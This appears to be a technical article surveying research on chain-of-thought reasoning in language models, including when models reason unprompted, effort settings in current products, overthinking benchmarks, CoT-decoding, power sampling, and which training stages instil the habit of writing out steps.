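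The results on semantic illusions are the hardest to explain by exposure to similar problems, because no formula connects the questions. Each one requires a different fact, such as that whales have no gills or that Michelangelo did not paint the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-3 gave the tempting wrong answer to 72% of the illusions and the right one to only 18%, although the team checked with follow-up questions that it could supply the relevant facts. ChatGPT-3.5 got 74% right and GPT-4 got 88%. Examples helped GPT-3 here too, but less, raising its score to about 64% after ten. The examples can't have supplied the facts needed for the next question, but they could have taught GPT-3 that a question may contain a false assumption and that the reply can correct it, which is a more general lesson than how to halve a difference in price.

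## Do current models decide for themselves when to work in steps?

By 2025, models normally wrote out steps without being asked, as ChatGPT had begun to do on word problems in 2023. Current models also vary how much they reason from one question to the next. This variation comes partly from training and partly from the settings and software around the model, so a user who sees ChatGPT pause before answering can't easily tell why.

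### What a request for steps was still worth in 2025

In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (June 2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues tested whether asking models to work in steps still helped. They gave eight models the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice problems in biology, physics and chemistry. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, they asked each question 25 times in each of three conditions. One prompt added "Think step by step", another told the model to answer "without any explanation or thinking", and the default added no instruction.

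In the default condition, most replies had a short chain of thought before the answer. Meincke and colleagues found that asking for steps made little difference to models that already did this. However, the default condition also dropped the answer format that the other two prompts required. This may explain some of the steps, because a model that can reply in any form has more room to show its working.

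Asking a model to work in steps helped more when the alternative was a direct answer. Five of the models had no built-in reasoning stage: Claude Sonnet 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Among these five, working in steps raised average accuracy over direct answers by 13.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7% for Sonnet 3.5. The smallest gain, 4.4% for GPT-4o-mini, could be due to chance.

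Working in steps also made some models less consistent. When Meincke and colleagues counted only the questions that a model got right all 25 times, Sonnet 3.5 still gained 10.1%, but Gemini 1.5 Pro lost 17.2%. Occasional mistakes in the working can lower this score a lot while hardly changing the average. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has a 78% chance of getting it right 25 times in a row, but at 97% the chance is only 47%.

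The other three were reasoning models, and the request had little effect on their accuracy. It raised average accuracy by 2.9% for o3-mini and 3.1% for o4-mini, lowered it by 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and made replies take 20–80% longer. Accuracy probably changed little because these models reason even when the prompt tells them not to, so both conditions included a chain of thought.

The change reached small models too. In *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025) tested 72 small or compressed models and found that, on GSM8K, a plain question worked at least as well as a request for steps. A version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters scored 84.7%, whereas Wei and colleagues had found that a chain of thought helped only models with about 100 billion parameters or more. Srivastava and colleagues think that newer training has already built reasoning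 into the models.

### When a direct answer is good enough

On many questions, working in steps adds almost nothing to a model's performance, so an immediate answer doesn't necessarily mean the model failed to reason. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,218 comparisons of chain-of-thought and direct-answer prompts from 110 papers. The average gain from steps was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of a coin), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, models averaged 56.8% with steps and 56.1% without.

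Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from cases where the question or the model's reply contained an equals sign. This is a clever but imperfect way to find questions that involve calculation. An equals sign in the reply shows that the model calculated something, so the method partly sorts questions by what the model did with them.

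Sprague and colleagues then looked at which part of the work benefits from written steps. They had models turn each maths problem into a short Python program, which served as a plan. Then either the model answered straight from the plan, the model worked through the plan in writing, or a Python interpreter ran the program. On many datasets, the plan alone accounted for little of the gain. Working through it in writing helped much more, and the interpreter usually did best. Written steps seem to help mostly because they let a model carry out operations and track the results, as we would expect if the text serves as memory.

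StrategyQA, which was designed to reward breaking a question into parts, was one exception outside mathematics and logic. Working in steps significantly improved results on it for 10 of the 14 models, although steps had not helped ChatGPT on it in 2023.

Reasoning models show a similar division. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning made almost no difference on questions that only required recalling a fact, however hard they were. A model that never learned an obscure date can't work it out by writing more. Difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to when a model should reason, and it matters more whether the answer depends on intermediate results.

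### Choices made by the model and choices made around it

A model can use ordinary next-token prediction to learn when to reason. After reading the question, it gives some probability to a token that opens a block of reasoning and some to tokens that begin the reply. Training can shift those probabilities according to the question. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) calls this a "branching action" and describes several methods that teach it. One of them, AdaptThink, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the reply's length and correctness.

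A *router* is a separate program that reads the question and chooses which model or mode will answer it, so the model that writes the answer doesn't make that choice. OpenAI used a router for GPT-5, which, according to *Exstill* (2026), sent each request to either a fast model or a deeper reasoning model. Users and programmers can also set the amount of reasoning.

Current products mix these arrangements, as the developers' documentation from late 2026 shows:

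| Product | What sets the amount of reasoning | Lowest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, for programmers | The model, guided by an effort level (high by default) | Low effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5, for programmers | The model, guided by an effort level (medium by default) | Low effort |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, for programmers | The model, guided by an effort level (medium by default) | Reasoning off |
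| GPT-6.1 Sol, for programmers | An effort level (medium by default) | Low effort |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, for programmers | An effort level (medium by default) | None |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | A level the user picks | Instant |
| ChatGPT Business | A level the user picks, and software that can add reasoning to Instant | Instant |

Anthropic's *Effort* page says that adaptive thinking, its name for reasoning that varies with the question, is "always on" for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. This means programmers can't disable it, but the model can still skip it. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* guide says that Claude keeps reasoning to a minimum at low effort, may skip it on simple questions at medium, almost always reasons at high, and always reasons at the two levels above high. The same model may therefore answer a question directly at one level and reason about it at another.

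The guide also mentions that Anthropic's software writes the effort value into the prompt, and the *Effort* page says that leaving the setting out has the same effect as choosing the default. The model's input therefore contains a signal about how much to reason even when the programmer has typed only a question. A chain of thought at high effort is thus hard to classify under the strict definition of unprompted reasoning. Reasoning at low effort is better evidence of a learned choice, because the signal then discourages reasoning. Anthropic says Claude still reasons at that level when a problem is difficult enough.

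OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists five effort levels that programmers can set for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max, and adds "none" for GPT-6.1 Terra.

ChatGPT has moved from automatic routing toward manual choice. When GPT-5.5 was current, OpenAI said that users who picked Instant might still get the Thinking mode if their request was complex. In August 2026, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a slider that lets Plus and Pro subscribers set the amount of thought for each reply. OpenAI now says that Instant doesn't switch to a higher level on these plans, even if the user types "think harder". Business subscribers still have an automatic option. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business models and limits* says that ChatGPT can add reasoning while Instant is selected, and that a setting called Higher intelligence controls this. The same question may therefore get different amounts of reasoning on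 different plans.

Google lets programmers set a maximum depth of reasoning for its older Gemini 3 models, but the model can use less (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025, *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3*). Google Cloud notes that programmers can't turn reasoning off for Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro.

Reasoning settings aren't comparable across companies. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) put the same questions to five models with reasoning enabled. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 33 reasoning tokens per call, GPT-5.5 wrote 84 and Qwen3.5 wrote 2,639.

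### Long reasoning on easy questions, short reasoning on hard ones

Researchers call it *overthinking* when a model reasons at length about a question that doesn't need it, and *underthinking* when it reasons too little about one that does. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measured both in 33 models.

For the easy set, they had a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, write questions in 72 fields, and kept only those that it then answered the same way eight times out of eight. One asks for the length in centimetres of a steel rod one metre long. They added 133 easy maths problems. The hard set combines puzzles in logic, geometry, graphs and games with 60 competition maths problems. These are the scores of models that can run with reasoning off or on:

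| Model | Easy questions correct, off → on | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Hard questions correct, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% → 93.8% | 1,519 | 6.9% → 29.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% → 98.1% | 1,588 | 14.0% → 47.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% → 98.3% | 1,632 | 18.9% → 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% → 99.3% | 706 | 32.1% → 58.3% |

Reasoning added between 1 and 5 points on the easy questions and used hundreds or thousands of tokens on each. On the hard questions it added between 22 and 37 points. That gain is large partly because Aggarwal and colleagues kept only hard tasks on which Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning beat Qwen3-235B without it by more than 10 points. They didn't use Sonnet 4 to select the tasks, so its 26-point gain is better evidence of how much reasoning helps.

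On the hard questions, models without a reasoning mode, or with it turned off, still wrote about 700 to 2,200 tokens per question rather than answering directly. Many presumably showed some working in the visible reply, but did too little of it or did it without enough care. In one recurring fault, a model wrote that it was searching a maze systematically but took the first plausible path.

Models wrote more when the questions were harder. OpenAI's o3 averaged 235 reasoning tokens on easy questions and about 6,300 on hard ones. Magistral Small, an open model, averaged 3,303 on easy questions and about 16,800 on hard ones, though 3,303 tokens is far too many for an easy question about centimetres.

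Models sometimes adjusted the length of their reasoning to the wrong cues. They reasoned much longer when the answer was a number, even if the number was a simple fact. They also used about 42 more tokens for each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question. Aggarwal and colleagues suspect that heavy training on mathematics leads models to treat numbers as a sign of difficulty. ChatGPT's uneven behaviour in 2023 also seemed to depend on how a problem looked.

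The wording of the prompt still had some effect, though a different one than in 2022. "Let's think step-by-step" made the Qwen3 models write about 10% more on easy questions without improving their accuracy. An instruction not to overthink shortened their reasoning by 23% without reducing accuracy on those questions.

A model can write a long answer without thinking the problem through. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy typically rises with the length of the reasoning up to a point, then falls. Some researchers use "underthinking" for a model that drops promising lines of thought too early, which can happen even in a very long reply. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a study in which wrong answers contained 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of direction than correct ones.

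### Can training or a router do better?

Researchers have trained models to choose more sensibly when to reason, at least in mathematics. On MATH-500, a sample of competition problems graded by difficulty, the model in *When2Think* (2026) reasoned on about 20% of the easiest problems and over 70% of the hardest. It reasoned on every problem from AIME, a harder competition. R1-Distill, a comparison model that always reasons, used an average of 1,199 tokens on the easiest MATH-500 problems.

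*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) reports a model that skipped reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 problems. The model was more accurate on the problems where it skipped reasoning, and the paper presents this as evidence that it had learned to choose well. Any model that saved its reasoning for harder problems would show the same pattern, so the comparison can't show whether each choice was the best one. A fairer test would run every problem with and without reasoning.

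It is also unclear how well such training carries over to other subjects. Aggarwal and colleagues found that AdaptThink cut reasoning tokens on easy questions by 82% in mathematics but only 37% in other subjects.

A router tested on the Qwen3 models cut the average reasoning on easy questions from 1,544 tokens to 876, so it still sent many of them to the reasoning mode. Accuracy on the hard questions fell from 45.9% to 41.7%, presumably because it sent some of those to the faster mode. A router makes both kinds of error because it has to estimate from the question alone how much work the answer will take. A reasoning model can also adjust as it goes, by continuing when one approach fails.

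### How well the newest models judge

The best evidence on models from autumn 2026 comes from visual puzzles. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents 125 puzzles that a model solves by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as moving a sofa around a corridor corner. It compares how much ten general-purpose models reasoned, nearly all at medium effort. GPT-6 Astra solved the most, 74.1%, using 319 reasoning tokens per attempt. Kimi K3, a large open model that has no medium setting and ran at high effort, solved 32.0% using 24,015 tokens per attempt.

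Ding and colleagues then compared how much each model reasoned on the hardest and easiest quarters of the puzzles. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest quarter as on the easiest, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 2.0 times as much and Gemini 4 Argon 1.9 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max wrote at most 1.07 times as much. Among the ten models, those with higher ratios generally solved more puzzles (correlation 0.82).

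Ding and colleagues conclude that stronger models succeed by "knowing where to think". The correlation is striking for so few models, but it doesn't establish what causes what, since a model that sees a puzzle more accurately may both solve it and recognise that it is hard. The token counts also cover whole attempts of up to 50 steps, so a model that makes more moves on hard puzzles could write more in total without reasoning longer before each move.

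At medium effort, Sonnet 5.5 didn't reason more on the puzzles that needed it. It wrote about the same amount on hard puzzles as on easy ones, and solved 37.1% of the puzzles overall. At the highest effort level it solved 74.4% of one set of the puzzles, so extra reasoning clearly helped. The failure at medium effort is partly due to the setting, which is below Anthropic's default for the model and is meant to make it economise.

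Other models gain little from a higher reasoning setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% on the puzzles at every level. In *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored between 59.1% and 59.8% at four depths of reasoning, although the deepest used about twice as much computation as the shallowest.

An average can also hide gains and losses that cancel out. On the commonsense trick questions in *BrainBench* (2026), reasoning raised GPT-5.4's overall score by 3.3 points, but the model gained 26.7 points on questions about what a speaker means and lost 26.7 on questions that invite a naive mistake about physics. These changes may rest on only a few questions, but they suggest that more reasoning can sometimes lead a model to abandon a correct first answer. Aggarwal and colleagues saw this directly on some easy questions, where models found the right answer early, kept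 reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

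## Is step-by-step reasoning already present before instruction training?

Base models can often write a correct step-by-step solution to a short, familiar problem before any training to follow instructions. They seldom do so under *greedy decoding*, which always picks the most probable next token. Wang and Zhou found such solutions by searching less probable continuations, without asking for steps in the prompt. Their method finds fewer correct solutions when a task is long or artificial, and the models may have learned the pattern for the solutions it does find from their pretraining text.

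### Ten beginnings for one answer

Wang and Zhou call their method *CoT-decoding* (CoT stands for chain of thought). It leaves the network unchanged and alters only how the software picks tokens:

1. The software gives the model the question, with "Q:" before it and "A:" after it so that the base model answers it.
2. The network ranks every token that could begin the answer, and the software takes the ten most probable.
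3. From each of these ten tokens, the software continues greedily to the end of the reply. This produces ten replies, or *paths*.
4. The software finds the final answer in each path, for example by taking the last number, and measures how confident the model was when it wrote that answer.
5. The software returns the answer from the most confident path, or lets the paths vote.

The confidence score for path k is

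Δₖ = (1/n) × Σₜ [p₁(t) − p₂(t)]

where n is the number of tokens in the answer, and p₁(t) and p₂(t) are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at the answer's t-th position. Suppose the answer is "60", written as the tokens "6" and "0". If the top two probabilities are 0.40 and 0.36 at the first position and 0.50 and 0.42 at the second, the gaps are 0.04 and 0.08, and the score is 0.06.

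The gap between the top two token probabilities is more informative than the top probability alone. A token with a probability of 0.5 is a firm choice if the runner-up has 0.05, but not if it has 0.45, as *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) points out in its account of the method. Wang and Zhou also tried using only the top probability, which did slightly worse.

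One of their examples comes from GSM8K. A glass costs $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and Kylar wants 16 glasses. Eight glasses cost $5 each and eight cost $3 each, so he pays 40 + 24 = $64. Wang and Zhou print five of the ten paths from PaLM-2 Large, a Google model:

| Rank of the first token | Reply | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | $60.00 | 0.029 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.058 |
| 3 | One sentence giving $60 | 0.058 |
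| 8 | One sentence giving $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | Working, then $64 | 0.994 |

The tenth path calculates the full price of all 16 glasses at $5 each, which is 16 × 5 = 80. It then calculates the 40% discount on eight of them, 8 × 5 = 40 and 40 × 0.4 = 16, and subtracts it to get 80 − 16 = 64.

Here the software changed only the first token, and every later token was the one the model gave the highest probability. A correct solution found this way means more than one found somewhere among all the model's possible outputs, because a language model gives some probability to almost any text.

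Wang and Zhou's weighted vote adds up the scores of all paths that reach the same answer and chooses the answer with the highest total. An ordinary vote among the five printed paths would pick $60 by four to one, but the weighted vote picks $64 because the four wrong paths have a combined score of only 0.177. In another problem, about selling duck eggs, four of the ten paths gave the correct answer of $18, with a total score of 3.49, and three gave $14, with a total of 0.24. Across GSM8K, however, the weighted vote added less than one percentage point compared with taking the most confident path.

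### How much reasoning the method recovered

These accuracies, in percent, are measured when the software takes the most confident path. Mistral-7B is a much smaller open model. The year-parity task is to determine whether a celebrity was born in an even or odd year.

| Task and base model | Greedy | Ten random samples, majority vote | CoT-decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, PaLM-2 Large | 34.8 | 40.6 | 63.2 |
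| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 9.9 | 12.9 | 25.1 |
| Year parity, PaLM-2 Large | 57.0 | not reported | 95.0 |

CoT-decoding brought the base PaLM-2 Large model most of the way to the 67.8% that its instruction-tuned version scored on GSM8K, but it needed ten replies per question. A prompt asking for steps did better than CoT-decoding with PaLM-2 Large, scoring 75.1% from a single reply, but worse with Mistral-7B, scoring 17.5%.

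Wang and Zhou read the most confident path for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88 of them. Only 72 of the 100 answers were correct, so at least 16 of the paths had steps but a wrong answer. After writing "80 − 16 = 64", a model only needs to copy the 64 as its answer, and it can copy a wrong result just as confidently. The confidence score is therefore better at finding paths with steps than at finding errors in them.

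When Wang and Zhou chose the path with the highest total probability out of the ten, accuracy on these questions was 37%, below the 44% for greedy decoding. Each extra token multiplies the reply's probability by a number below one, so this method favours short replies, which leave out the working.

### Why ordinary sampling finds fewer solutions

Sampling each token at random can miss step-by-step reasoning because base models strongly favour first tokens that lead to a direct answer. If the first token that leads to reasoning has a probability of 1%, for example, ten random samples have less than a 10% chance of including it. CoT-decoding always tries that token if it ranks among the top ten. Even if one of the random samples contains the reasoning, an ordinary majority vote may still select a direct answer.

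Random choices later in the reply can also cause errors in a calculation. With one reply per question, Mistral-7B scored between 4.9% and 7.5% on GSM8K under three common random sampling methods, all below its score with greedy decoding.

Where the paths separate also matters. Once a model has begun its reply with a wrong number, later changes seldom correct it. Questions about whether a year is odd or even are an exception, because a reply that starts "Nicolas Cage was born in" can still continue with either "1964" or "an odd year".

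### An ability is not a habit

CoT-decoding adds no instruction to the prompt, but it still intervenes in how the model answers. It forces a first token that the model would rarely have picked, then selects among the resulting replies by a rule that favours written steps. PaLM-2 Large would have answered $60 if asked the glasses question in the ordinary way. The experiment therefore shows that the base model can produce the steps, but not that it reasons on its own.

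Even instruction-tuned models sometimes skip reasoning steps that they could write. CoT-decoding raised the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B from 31.2% to 38.2% on GSM8K and from 37.8% to 66.5% on MultiArith, partly by finding reasoning steps for questions the model would otherwise have answered immediately.

The ability also weakens as solutions get longer. On Wang and Zhou's artificial tasks, PaLM-2 Large could produce correct chains when the solution took one or two steps but struggled when it took three or more. On questions about a coin that two people may have flipped, CoT-decoding raised accuracy from 70% to 94%. With four people, it raised accuracy only from 48% to 55%, hardly better than guessing. In one failed path, the model listed who had flipped the coin and who hadn't, then lost track of which side was up.

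The pattern is less regular in arithmetic. On the hardest expressions, accuracy rose from 0% to 16%, a gain about as large as the 17 points on the easiest ones. But 16% is still very low, and the model tended to calculate left to right even where multiplication should come first. Wang and Zhou think correct chains are rarer on such tasks because the pretraining text contains fewer examples like them. Worked examples in the prompt then have to teach the model a procedure, whereas on school maths they mostly bring out one it already has.

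### Answers that have no fixed form

CoT-decoding needs to locate the answer and recognise when two paths reach the same one. This is easy with numbers but harder when one path ends with "they were all presidents" and another with "each held the presidency". *GCoT-Decoding* (Luo, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to questions whose answers can be worded in different ways.

The most probable first tokens often lead to near copies of the same mistake. One decoding program therefore starts its paths from the tokens ranked 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, following the Fibonacci sequence, so that ten paths reach down to rank 89. If the model's confidence drops sharply partway through a path, the program goes back to just before the drop and tries other tokens.

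After each path, the software adds "So the answer is:" and the model generates a short answer. The score is the average gap between the top two tokens in this answer, multiplied by a factor that favours longer reasoning. A second, small network then groups answers with similar meanings, and the software selects the group with the highest total score.

On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the new method raised the share of replies containing the reference answer from 42.8% under greedy decoding to 54.6% for Gemma-7B, and from 60.6% to 67.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. A version of CoT-decoding adapted to these questions scored 25.7% and 40.9%, respectively. On a task about what a pronoun refers to, however, Qwen2.5-14B's score fell from 44.4% to 38.9% with the new method.

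These gains are weaker evidence of reasoning than the GSM8K results, because many SQuAD answers can be copied from the passage and a longer reply is more likely to contain the reference answer. In one of Luo and colleagues' examples, the first three paths classify a list of wars as "diplomatic initiatives", while the path from the eighth-ranked token produces the correct answer, "historical wars", followed by an explanation. Because the explanation comes after the answer, the model didn't use those written steps to reach it.

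Luo and colleagues also repeated the original method, CoT-decoding, on GSM8K. It raised Mistral-7B from 10.5% to 21.9%, close to Wang and Zhou's result. Their own method scored 18.0% on the same test, and it beat CoT-decoding on GSM8K for only one of three models. When they generated its paths by ordinary random sampling but kept the scoring and grouping, Gemma-7B dropped from 21.8% to less than 10%, evidently because too few of the sampled replies contained a solution for the scoring and grouping to help much.

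### Favouring the likeliest whole reply

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) took another approach, called *power sampling*. Lowering a model's *temperature* setting makes the most probable next token even more probable at each step. Power sampling applies the same idea to the whole reply. It aims to draw each reply x in proportion to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the reply's probability under the model and α = 4 in the main tests.

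Low-temperature sampling and power sampling can favour different first steps. Suppose a model starts with A 40% of the time and always finishes it the same way. It starts with B 60% of the time and then picks one of two equally likely endings, so each complete B reply has a probability of 30%. With an exponent of 4, low-temperature sampling weights the first steps by 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks A only about 16% of the time. Power sampling weights complete replies, which gives 0.4⁴ for A and 0.3⁴ + 0.3⁴ for B. It picks A about 61% of the time because the single most likely reply begins with A. This may help in reasoning, where a likely first step can lead to many poor continuations.

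There are too many possible replies to add up all their probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their method writes the reply in blocks. After each block, it picks a random point in the reply so far, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version by a rule that favours likelier text. It does this ten times per block. On MATH-500, the method generates about nine times as many tokens as a normal reply.

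The table compares it with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that rewards correct final answers. HumanEval is a set of programming problems.

| Base model and test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |

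Sampling alone brought these base models close to the trained versions in mathematics and past them in programming. However, the maths prompts Karan and Du published include "Please reason step by step", so those results show how well base models reason when asked to. Lower temperature also accounts for most of the gain, including 19.4 of the 25.2 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

Three later methods made the approach much faster. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) reports generating replies more than ten times faster, and *Power-SMC* (2026), which develops several replies in parallel, reports a speed-up of 7 to 40 times. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) focus the rewriting on points where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. Their method reached 75.8% on MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and ran up to 12.6 times faster than the original.

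The theory behind power sampling may not explain why it works. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, compared *Power-SMC* with a much simpler procedure that writes 16 replies in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of the four most likely. On MATH-500, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.6% with *Power-SMC* and 70.0% with the simpler procedure. When Talwar and colleagues trained that model to follow the power distribution more exactly, its replies collapsed into very short ones. This is the same bias towards short text that made whole-reply probability a poor guide for Wang and Zhou. It probably does less harm when the prompt already asks for steps and the software only approximates the power distribution.

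Power sampling has a clearer limit on harder problems. It makes a model's likely solutions even likelier, which can't help much when those solutions are wrong. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested it on AIME problems, also with a prompt that asked for steps. On the 2025 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 13.8% with power sampling and 13.3% with greedy decoding, while the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 22.9%. On the 2024 problems, power sampling did worse than greedy decoding. Across these tests, the share of replies with no final answer also rose from 12.2% to 22.4%.

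### One opening, and where its effect comes from

CoT-decoding searches for a new opening on every question. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, found that one fixed opening can work for a whole set of problems. They tried 20 probable openings on 30 maths problems and, without using the correct answers, chose the one after which a model's answers agreed with one another most often. For Olmo-3-7B, an open base model, this was a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Starting every reply with this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 42% to 78%.

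Longer replies don't explain the whole gain, since some other openings made replies about twice as long but scored lower than using no opening. Timing also mattered, as placing "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph gave about 70%, but at the start of any of the next four it gave 30% or less.

The likely reason is the training data. Olmo's pretraining ended with *mid-training*, a stage on selected text that included many worked solutions written by other models. "Okay" is the first word of 83% of these solutions. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of this data and repeated the mid-training. They then made the model begin its replies with "Chicken", and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 37.2%. A model trained on the unedited sample reached 2.4% with the same opening, and on one problem it made up a question about chicken nuggets.

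They did the same to an instruction, replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text. With "Think duck duck goose" in the prompt, accuracy rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as with "Think step by step". These scores are low, but the comparison suggests that "Think step by step" works partly because similar words accompanied worked solutions in training.

This affects how to interpret reasoning in a base model. Olmo had no instruction training, but its pretraining data contained a great many step-by-step solutions. The same may be true of PaLM-2 and Mistral-7B, whose pretraining text isn't public. Wang and Zhou had to discard some of Mistral's alternative paths because they resembled training data. The GSM8K problems themselves may also have been in that data, which would need separate tests. Verbatim recall is a less likely explanation for correct answers on the year-parity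 task. Few texts say that Nicolas Cage was born in an even year, so the model probably recalled 1964 and then worked out that it was even.

Mid-training can't be the only source of the effect, because opening with "Okay" improved accuracy before that stage and still helped when Wang and colleagues removed the word from the mid-training data. A good opening helps less on hard problems. When Zhang and colleagues made Qwen3-4B-Base begin with "Alright", its accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the way to the 19.3% of the version trained with reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues found no opening that worked for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because its training data presented reasoning differently.

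## Which stage of training makes a model write out its reasoning?

No single stage is responsible, because a model has to learn three things: the *ability* to solve a problem in steps, the *habit* of doing so when given only a question, and a *wording* for the steps, such as "wait" before a correction. Text the model sees before reinforcement learning supplies much of the ability and most of the wording. The habit can come from any stage whose examples or rewards favour written steps. Reinforcement learning mainly makes a model use its ability more reliably, though under some conditions it also extends it.

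A model may be able to reason in steps but not do so by default. PaLM-2 Large could solve the problem about the glasses in steps, but Wang and Zhou needed CoT-decoding to find that solution.

### Pretraining: facts that rarely appear together

Writing out steps gives a model no new information about the world, so it isn't obvious why it should help. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, trace the benefit to how text is organised. Most documents cover a few closely related things. Encyclopedia pages on France name the capital, and pages on Paris describe its climate, but pages on France seldom mention the capital's climate. A model asked about the climate of France's capital should do better if it first writes that the capital is Paris, because its training text links France to Paris and Paris to its climate.

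In terms of probability, a model that has rarely seen A and C together can go through an intermediate fact B:

P(C|A) = Σ_B P(C|B) × P(B|A)

This works if A affects C only through B.

Prystawski and colleagues prove that intermediate steps help in a simple case, where each variable in a chain depends on the one before it and the training data shows only neighbouring pairs. The training objective also pulls every prediction towards equal odds. When the best model under this objective answers directly about two distant variables, it gives equal odds, because the training data never shows them together. If it works through the variables in between, its answer is a mixture of the true probability and equal odds. For example, if the true probability is 0.9 and has a weight of 0.6 in the mixture, the stepwise answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. This is off by 0.16, while the direct answer of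 0.5 is off by 0.4.

They then trained small transformers on artificial data with 100 yes-or-no variables. Each training sample showed a cluster of linked variables, and 25 strongly related pairs never appeared together. On those pairs, the models predicted much better when they first wrote out values for relevant variables that connected the two. It made little difference whether the experimenters or the model chose the connecting variables. Writing out irrelevant variables didn't help, and intermediate steps brought little benefit when each training sample showed nearly all the variables. For related pairs that had appeared together in training, the models could recall the link, and their direct answers were already almost exactly right.

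The experiment better explains why steps are useful than why a model writes them. Every training sample named a target variable at the start and gave its value last, after the other variables. A model that wrote other variables first was therefore following the only format in its training data. Ordinary text has no such rule, and a web page may give an answer with no working.

### Pretraining text that already looks like a lesson

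Developers can also build the habit into the pretraining text. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers did so by joining questions directly to their answers, which would explain why Qwen2.5-Math-7B did best without a template. Its average score fell from 38.2% with the bare question to 23.8% with four worked examples in the prompt. Examples normally help a base model by showing it what to do, but here they seem to have disrupted something the model already did.

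The suspicion is based partly on Qwen2.5-Math's pretraining, which included question-and-answer pairs from data for chat models. If the suspicion is correct, the "base" model had already had something close to instruction tuning. Liu and colleagues couldn't inspect the data, so this remains a hypothesis. They also counted answers rather than written steps, but the model scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given bare questions, and a model of this size very probably needs written steps to do that.

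Researchers tested how such text affects later training by further training Llama-3.2-3B, a base model weak at maths, on mathematical web pages. They then trained one version again on questions joined to their answers. Reinforcement learning barely improved the original Llama but improved the further-trained versions much more.

### Mid-training: when "wait" arrives

The developers of OLMo-3 have released saved versions of the model from every stage of its training, so outsiders can find the stage at which a behaviour changed. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, used these versions to trace the word "wait", which many reasoning models write before they reconsider a step. They gave each version MATH-500 problems and counted the word in its replies.

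After the main pretraining stage, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 0.1% of the problems. After mid-training, on data that included reasoning written by other models, it wrote "wait" 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens and solved 35.7%. So the ability and the wording both appeared during mid-training. This fits the earlier experiment in which "chicken" became a useful opening after researchers replaced "okay" with it in the mid-training text.

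These figures don't show when OLMo-3 started writing out its reasoning without being asked, because the prompt told it to solve each problem step by step. A test of this would give every saved version of the model only the question, without that instruction.

### Fine-tuning on examples

Instruction tuning can directly teach a model to write out its reasoning, since its examples can pair a plain question with a step-by-step answer. One version of this explanation is that ChatGPT had memorised an instruction to write steps.

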